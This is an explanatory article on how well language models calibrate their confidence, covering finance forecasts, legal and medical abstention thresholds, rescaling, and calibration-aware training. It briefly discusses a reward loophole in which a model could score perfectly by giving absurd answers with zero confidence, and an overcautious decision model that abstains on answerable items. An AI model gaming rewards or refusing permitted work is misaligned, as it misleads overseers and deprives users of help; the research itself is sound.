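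GPT-4o was far better calibrated than the company executives in an earlier survey. But a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns would have covered 79.0% of outcomes. GPT-4o's task was mainly to describe a spread already present in the data it was given, much as models with access to life tables could state the odds of survival. Both ends of its ranges were lower than the historical percentiles, so the ranges left too much room for losses and too little for large gains. These two errors partly cancel in the coverage figure.

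In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), more reasoning didn't consistently help. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues suggest in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) that models consider only the central part of the plausible values. That would make their ranges worst for judging how bad a loss could be, which is where an investor most needs them.

A model can estimate economic statistics accurately and still give poor ranges for how far off its estimates might be. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models with web search could estimate 16 American economic statistics, including inflation and employment, before their release. Over six months, GPT-5 did about as well overall as the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. One of the study's two scores simulated a $1 bet each hour on the model's latest estimate, however strong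 or weak the evidence for it. The study shows that GPT-5's estimates were good, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 could give good ranges for their likely error.

### Picking stocks by confidence

A model's confidence is much less useful for predicting which stocks will do best. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank ten stocks by their expected return in the next week, based on the previous 12 weeks. It favoured recent winners, as human investors do, although stocks in the sample tended to reverse their recent moves. Its rankings were therefore negatively related to actual returns, but its confidence in them averaged 73%. Adjusting for its confidence didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

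Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026, *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*) studied smaller open models that read news about a technology-heavy set of large American stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. An investor can use a model's confidence to choose which predictions to act on or to decide how much to bet. Only the order of the confidence scores matters for choosing predictions, and the models' scores did little to separate good predictions from bad ones.

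The size of the confidence score also matters when deciding how much to bet. The experiment set each position in proportion to 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the confidence. At 90% confidence the position is 0.8, while at 52%, which may be closer to the real odds for a stock's direction, it is 0.04. An investor can shrink all the positions to reach a chosen level of risk, but the right adjustment depends on the scores. When Singh and Rezaeimanesh combined one set of confidence scores with an adjustment fitted to another, the portfolio's risk could be up to 2.8 times the intended level. A firm that switches to a new model without refitting the adjustment could make the same mistake.

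### Advice to individual investors

None of these experiments tested models on what a particular person should do with their money. The professional tasks in PRBench come closer, but its score for handling uncertainty combines many criteria.

Suppose someone with a 5% mortgage asks whether to repay it early or invest in shares for ten years, and shares have a 65% chance of doing better than repayment. A well-calibrated model would report the 65%, but this isn't the probability that investing is the right advice. Someone with large savings could sensibly take the risk, while a person who might lose their job and need the money could sensibly repay the loan.

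Advice to buy shares may have been reasonable given the odds, even if the shares later fall. Researchers could score the 65% forecast along with many others like it, but they would have to judge the recommendation by other criteria, such as whether the model asked about the person's job and savings, gave the odds of a loss and explained why someone else might choose differently.

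## Using confidence to decide when to answer, hedge or refer

A law firm or clinic that uses a language model has to decide which answers to pass on and which to send to a person. That depends on how likely an answer is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Say that a referral costs 1 unit, perhaps half an hour of a lawyer's time, and a wrong answer costs *k* units. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, using it costs *k*(1 − *p*) on average, while referring it costs 1. Using it is cheaper when

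$$k(1-p) < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.8 if a wrong answer is five times as bad as a referral, and 0.9 if it is ten times as bad. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that Chow formalized this trade-off between errors and rejections decades before language models.

The formula penalizes every referral, even one that catches a mistake. If a firm penalizes only unnecessary referrals, the average penalty for referring is *p* instead of 1, and the threshold becomes *k*/(*k* + 1), or 0.83 for *k* = 5 and 0.91 for *k* = 10. Choosing *k* is harder. Demir found no empirical estimate of it for legal research, and it varies from question to question. In the antibiotic example, the model's stated confidence in the wrong drug was 85% and its token probability was 59%. A clinic with *k* = 5 would accept the answer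 if it used the stated confidence and refer it if it used the token probability.

A model can also hedge by answering with a warning to double-check. Suppose the warning takes 0.3 units of the reader's time and halves the expected loss from a wrong answer. With *k* = 10, the expected loss from a hedged answer is then 0.3 + 5(1 − *p*). The model should answer plainly above 94% confidence, hedge between 86% and 94%, and refer the question below 86%. This works only if readers act on the warning and the model doesn't attach one to every answer.

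### What overconfidence does to the rule

The model introduced at the start answered 100 legal questions. It stated 95% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 were right, and 70% confidence in the other 40, of which 28 were right. The table shows the total cost of several ways to use the model.

| Policy | Cost if *k* = 5 | Cost if *k* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use every answer | 120 | 240 |
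| Refer every question | 100 | 100 |
| Apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence | 100 | 160 |
| Apply it after correcting 95% to 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Use the 76 right answers and refer the 24 wrong ones | 24 | 24 |

With *k* = 10, the firm accepts the 60 answers with 95% confidence because they appear to meet the 90% threshold. Twelve are wrong, which costs 120, and the 40 referrals bring the total to 160. Without the model, referring all 100 questions would have cost 100. With *k* = 5, the overconfidence happens to do no harm, because those 60 answers are exactly 80% accurate, which is the threshold for that value of *k*.

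Lowering the model's confidence to match its accuracy prevents the loss, but the firm then refers every question and gains nothing from the model. For the firm to benefit, the model's confidence must tend to be higher when its answers are right than when they are wrong.

### Telling the model the rule

The simplest approach would be to state a confidence threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues have proposed. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using short factual questions and 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

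Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Most still barely responded to the threshold. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond, but hardly at all when they had to judge their own answers. Leading models may respond better. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering.

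A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model abstains more when the stakes are higher. It is safer to take a confidence score from the model and apply the abstention threshold outside it.

### Rescaling confidence

Before applying a threshold, a developer can correct the scores using questions with known answers. Temperature scaling does this for token probabilities by dividing every option's score by one number, *T*, before turning the scores into probabilities:

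$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer picks the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the known answers. A value above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With *T* = 2, the probabilities for the four antibiotics change from 59%, 36%, 3% and 2% to 46%, 36%, 10% and 8%. The model still picks nitrofurantoin, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers and so can't correct a wrong one. Percentages the model states in its answer need a different method, such as replacing each percentage with how often answers at that level were correct. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) lists several such methods, all of which leave the model itself unchanged.

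In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), temperature-scaled token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 to 0.11, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. Moon found that preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, made models about 9 points more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, with almost no change in accuracy. After temperature scaling, the models were about as well calibrated as they had been before that training, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well. The training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information it carried about which answers were right.

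Rescaling confidence scores takes little computation, but it requires labelled questions. For one model, Moon found that applying a threshold of 0.75 to the rescaled scores did worse than never answering when 100 labelled questions were used for rescaling, and slightly better when 200 were used. Using all 2,540 added little. Changing the threshold without rescaling the scores is an alternative, though Demir also needed labelled data to find the right cut-off. When Demir made GPT-6 Luna abstain whenever its stated confidence was below 90%, its wrong answers fell to about the level achieved by a second model's veto.

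The labelled questions must also resemble the ones the model will be asked. Moon rescaled P(True) on ordinary trivia and applied the rescaling to a set that includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of these questions and scored worse than if they had abstained on every one. Rescaling on the obscure set made the models overcautious on trivia, which did less damage.

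Even with suitable labels, the gains shrank as the stakes rose. At a threshold of 0.5, the 12 models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 0.9, they answered only 4% and got 89% of those right, so they scored almost the same as if they had never answered.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model to give more accurate confidence estimates. Training on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knew. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will produce overconfidence.

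The Brier score provides a better incentive, because its expected value is lowest when the model's confidence *c* equals the true probability *p* of being right:

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a version for confidence that a model writes as text, where the model gets its best expected score by choosing the available number closest to the true probability that its answer is correct.

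Used alone, this reward has a loophole. A model could give an absurd answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding the ordinary reward for correctness:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, while a deliberately wrong one earns nothing, so the model should give its best answer and an honest probability. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't have this guarantee, because its penalties can grow without limit. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used it anyway but avoided the problem by fixing each answer before training the confidence.

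Decision models such as Jev also rely on this idea. TypeSafe hasn't published the details of Jev's training, but *Narrow Decision Models* describes an open imitation. Its training samples one option and gives a reward of *z* − *p*, where *z* is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. An option given a 95% probability that is right 80% of the time receives an average reward of −0.15, so training lowers its probability until it matches how often the option is right.

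### Do the gains survive on unfamiliar questions?

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require several pieces of evidence, after removing some of that evidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia and then tested it on medical exam questions. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma, a small medical model, on questions about medical images. The table compares each trained model with its original version or, for Qwen, with the same model trained on the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

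| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, questions like those in training | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, six unfamiliar question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Llama, trivia as in training | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama, medical exam questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| MedGemma, images like those in training | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
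| MedGemma, hardest unfamiliar images | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Much of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, but not all of it. Qwen's calibration error was seven times as high on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Llama became much better calibrated on medical questions without any medical training, although its AUROC of 0.66 would leave many errors undetected. Its ECE didn't improve on unfamiliar common-sense questions. *CALIBER* likewise found that gains from training on mathematics carried over to science and trivia questions, but that calibration on unfamiliar material remained difficult.

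The last row is the most worrying for medicine. MedGemma got only 23% of those questions right. Its ECE implies that its mean confidence after training was at most about 42%, so a clinic would rightly refer most cases. But its AUROC was at chance, so the clinic couldn't use its confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Part of the training pulled confidence towards 50% unless there was evidence to move it, which can lower ECE on hard questions without improving that distinction.

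Training takes more computation than rescaling. Each training run by Bani-Harouni and colleagues took seven days on one graphics processor, though the trained model needs only a few extra tokens to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues' model was best calibrated when it wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty, which made its responses more than twice as long as the ordinary model's. Prompting the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its expected calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward. All the models were small, and results may differ for the largest models.

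### Training models to abstain

A related approach is to reward abstention directly. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and most reward models give higher scores to helpful, fluent answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained to score abstention higher when the documents provided don't contain the answer to a legal question.

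Researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they assembled several sets of passages, some with the passage containing the answer and some without it. Four language models answered from these passages, and other models judged the answers. When the needed passage was missing, the researchers ranked an abstention above any attempt to answer. When it was present, they ranked answers by whether each was supported, correct and complete.

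The best version of Ministral-8B, a small open model, chose the better of two answers 84.9% of the time, up from 59.3% before training. Most of the gain depended on correcting for length. Abstentions tend to be shorter than answers, so a reward model can learn to judge responses by length instead of support. Without the correction, the model reached only 66.0% with similar training data.

The gains carried over unevenly to American law. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on questions about housing statutes but by only 4.3 points on bar exam questions, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Two Qwen models improved by less than 3 points on either test. The American tests compared right legal conclusions with wrong ones, so they don't show whether the preference for abstaining carried over. The researchers did not use the reward models to train a chatbot, and no lawyer checked the judgements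 behind the training data.

Moon's experiments show that trained abstention can be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was below the threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The same training worked better on a Qwen model. At a threshold not used in training, it beat both its untrained version and a policy of always abstaining, though Moon ran that test only once.

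### Presenting the answer as a user's

Models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest pasting the model's answer into a user's message before asking how likely it is to be right. This takes only one more short request and doesn't require labels, retraining or access to the model's internals.

On general-knowledge questions, the change lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10 when confidence was measured with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with a verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were between 0.08 and 0.11. Most of the tested answers were wrong, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

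The models also remained overconfident. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared to be the user's, it was still between 135% and 243%. A firm that accepted answers with at least 90% confidence would accept too many unless it also rescaled the confidence scores.

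### Accepting an answer when two models agree

A second model can catch mistakes that the first makes with high confidence, as long as the two make different mistakes. Demir tested three ways to combine an ordinary generative model with a decision model, using the lists of court holdings that sometimes left out the right one.

With the agreement policy, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. With the veto policy, it accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none" is above a threshold. The third policy mainly saves money. The decision model answers the items it is confident enough about, and the system calls the more expensive generative model only for the rest.

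The table shows the agreement policy's results per 100 items for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Perplexity's pplx-decider. It uses Demir's penalties, which are *k* for a wrong citation and 1 for sending an item to a person even though the right holding was present.

| Policy | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost, *k* = 1 | Cost, *k* = 5 | Cost, *k* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21 | 95 | 187 |
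| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| Refer every item | 0 | about 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The agreement policy halved the number of wrong citations and increased the cost of running the models by only about 1%. It is worth using once a wrong citation costs a firm slightly more than an unnecessary review. But if a wrong citation costs ten times as much as an unnecessary review, the firm would do better to refer every item to a person than to use this policy. At that ratio, the best policy for most pairs of models referred more than half of the items and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

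A cautious model can cause many unnecessary reviews and still give about as many wrong citations as a less cautious one. Jev picked a wrong holding least often when the right one was missing, but it also abstained on 26.2% of the items that had a right holding and made other mistakes on those items. Over the whole test, Jev gave about 18 wrong citations per 100 items, almost the same as Gemini, and caused about 18 unnecessary reviews, compared with Gemini's three. By Demir's measure, Jev alone would be the better choice only if a wrong citation counted as roughly 25 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

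Agreement is also less informative when models share leanings. On split court decisions, pairs of models agreed with each other far more often than with the courts, so a policy of accepting answers when models agree would have accepted many answers in cases where the judges disagreed.

### Questions without an answer key

The main objection to these remedies is that they depend on labelled questions, and unsettled questions have no labels. Suppose a developer rescales a model's confidence on bar exam questions, and the model then reports 80% confidence in its answer to a client's question on which the federal appeals courts disagree. On the exam, 80% meant that four in five such answers matched the answer key. The exam data don't show how that number relates to the client's odds in court or to the share of judges who would agree. Moon's thresholds failed even when both sets of questions had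 known answers, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that its calibration isn't guaranteed to hold after a change of dataset.

Some remedies for miscalibration don't need labeled answers. Developers don't have to know the right answer to present an answer as the user's or to check whether two models agree. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a method that adjusts a tuned model's confidence using the better-calibrated base model it came from. Demir trained a small Qwen model only on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 items. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, and its accuracy rose to match Jev's. But the small model also picked up Jev's excessive caution, and Demir needed an answer key to find out how well the training had worked. Without one, a developer can't tell whether lowering a model's confidence has improved its calibration.

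A stronger reply is to use expert opinion as the label. The proof for the Brier score doesn't require a right answer. If the outcome is whether a randomly chosen expert holds a view, the expected score is lowest when the model's confidence in that view equals the share of experts who hold it. Training on fractions is also practical. For each question, Senoglu and colleagues used the share of ten sampled answers that were right as the target. A developer could instead use the split of votes on a medical panel or a divided court, or the results of a survey of economists. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) addresses a related problem, training models to give a distribution over several answers instead of a single one.

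Enough reliable votes are hard to get. If 70% of all specialists favour an operation, the share in a random panel of ten could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and some members' knowledge may be out of date. Liu and colleagues cite research on how disagreement among human labellers makes calibration harder to evaluate.

Vote shares also don't fit the cost rule, which assumes that a referral resolves the question. If doctors are split 70 to 30 on an operation, a model with an 80% confidence threshold would refer the patient to a specialist, who would give one of the two opinions. The patient would pay for the referral and might never learn that doctors disagree.

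The model should therefore also state whether experts dispute the point. If they don't, the usual confidence threshold applies. If they do, the model should describe the positions and how many experts hold each, and refer the person for help making the decision rather than for a definitive answer. Training a model to do this requires labels for whether experts disagree, but not for who is right.

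The same reasoning determines when the model should warn that experts may disagree. Let *q* be the probability that experts dispute the point, and suppose that failing to mention a dispute is *m* times as harmful as giving an unnecessary warning. If an unnecessary warning counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is *mq* from staying silent and 1 − *q* from warning, so the model should warn whenever *q* is above 1/(*m* + 1). With *m* = 5, it should mention a possible dispute once *q* exceeds about 17%, even if it is confident about its own answer.
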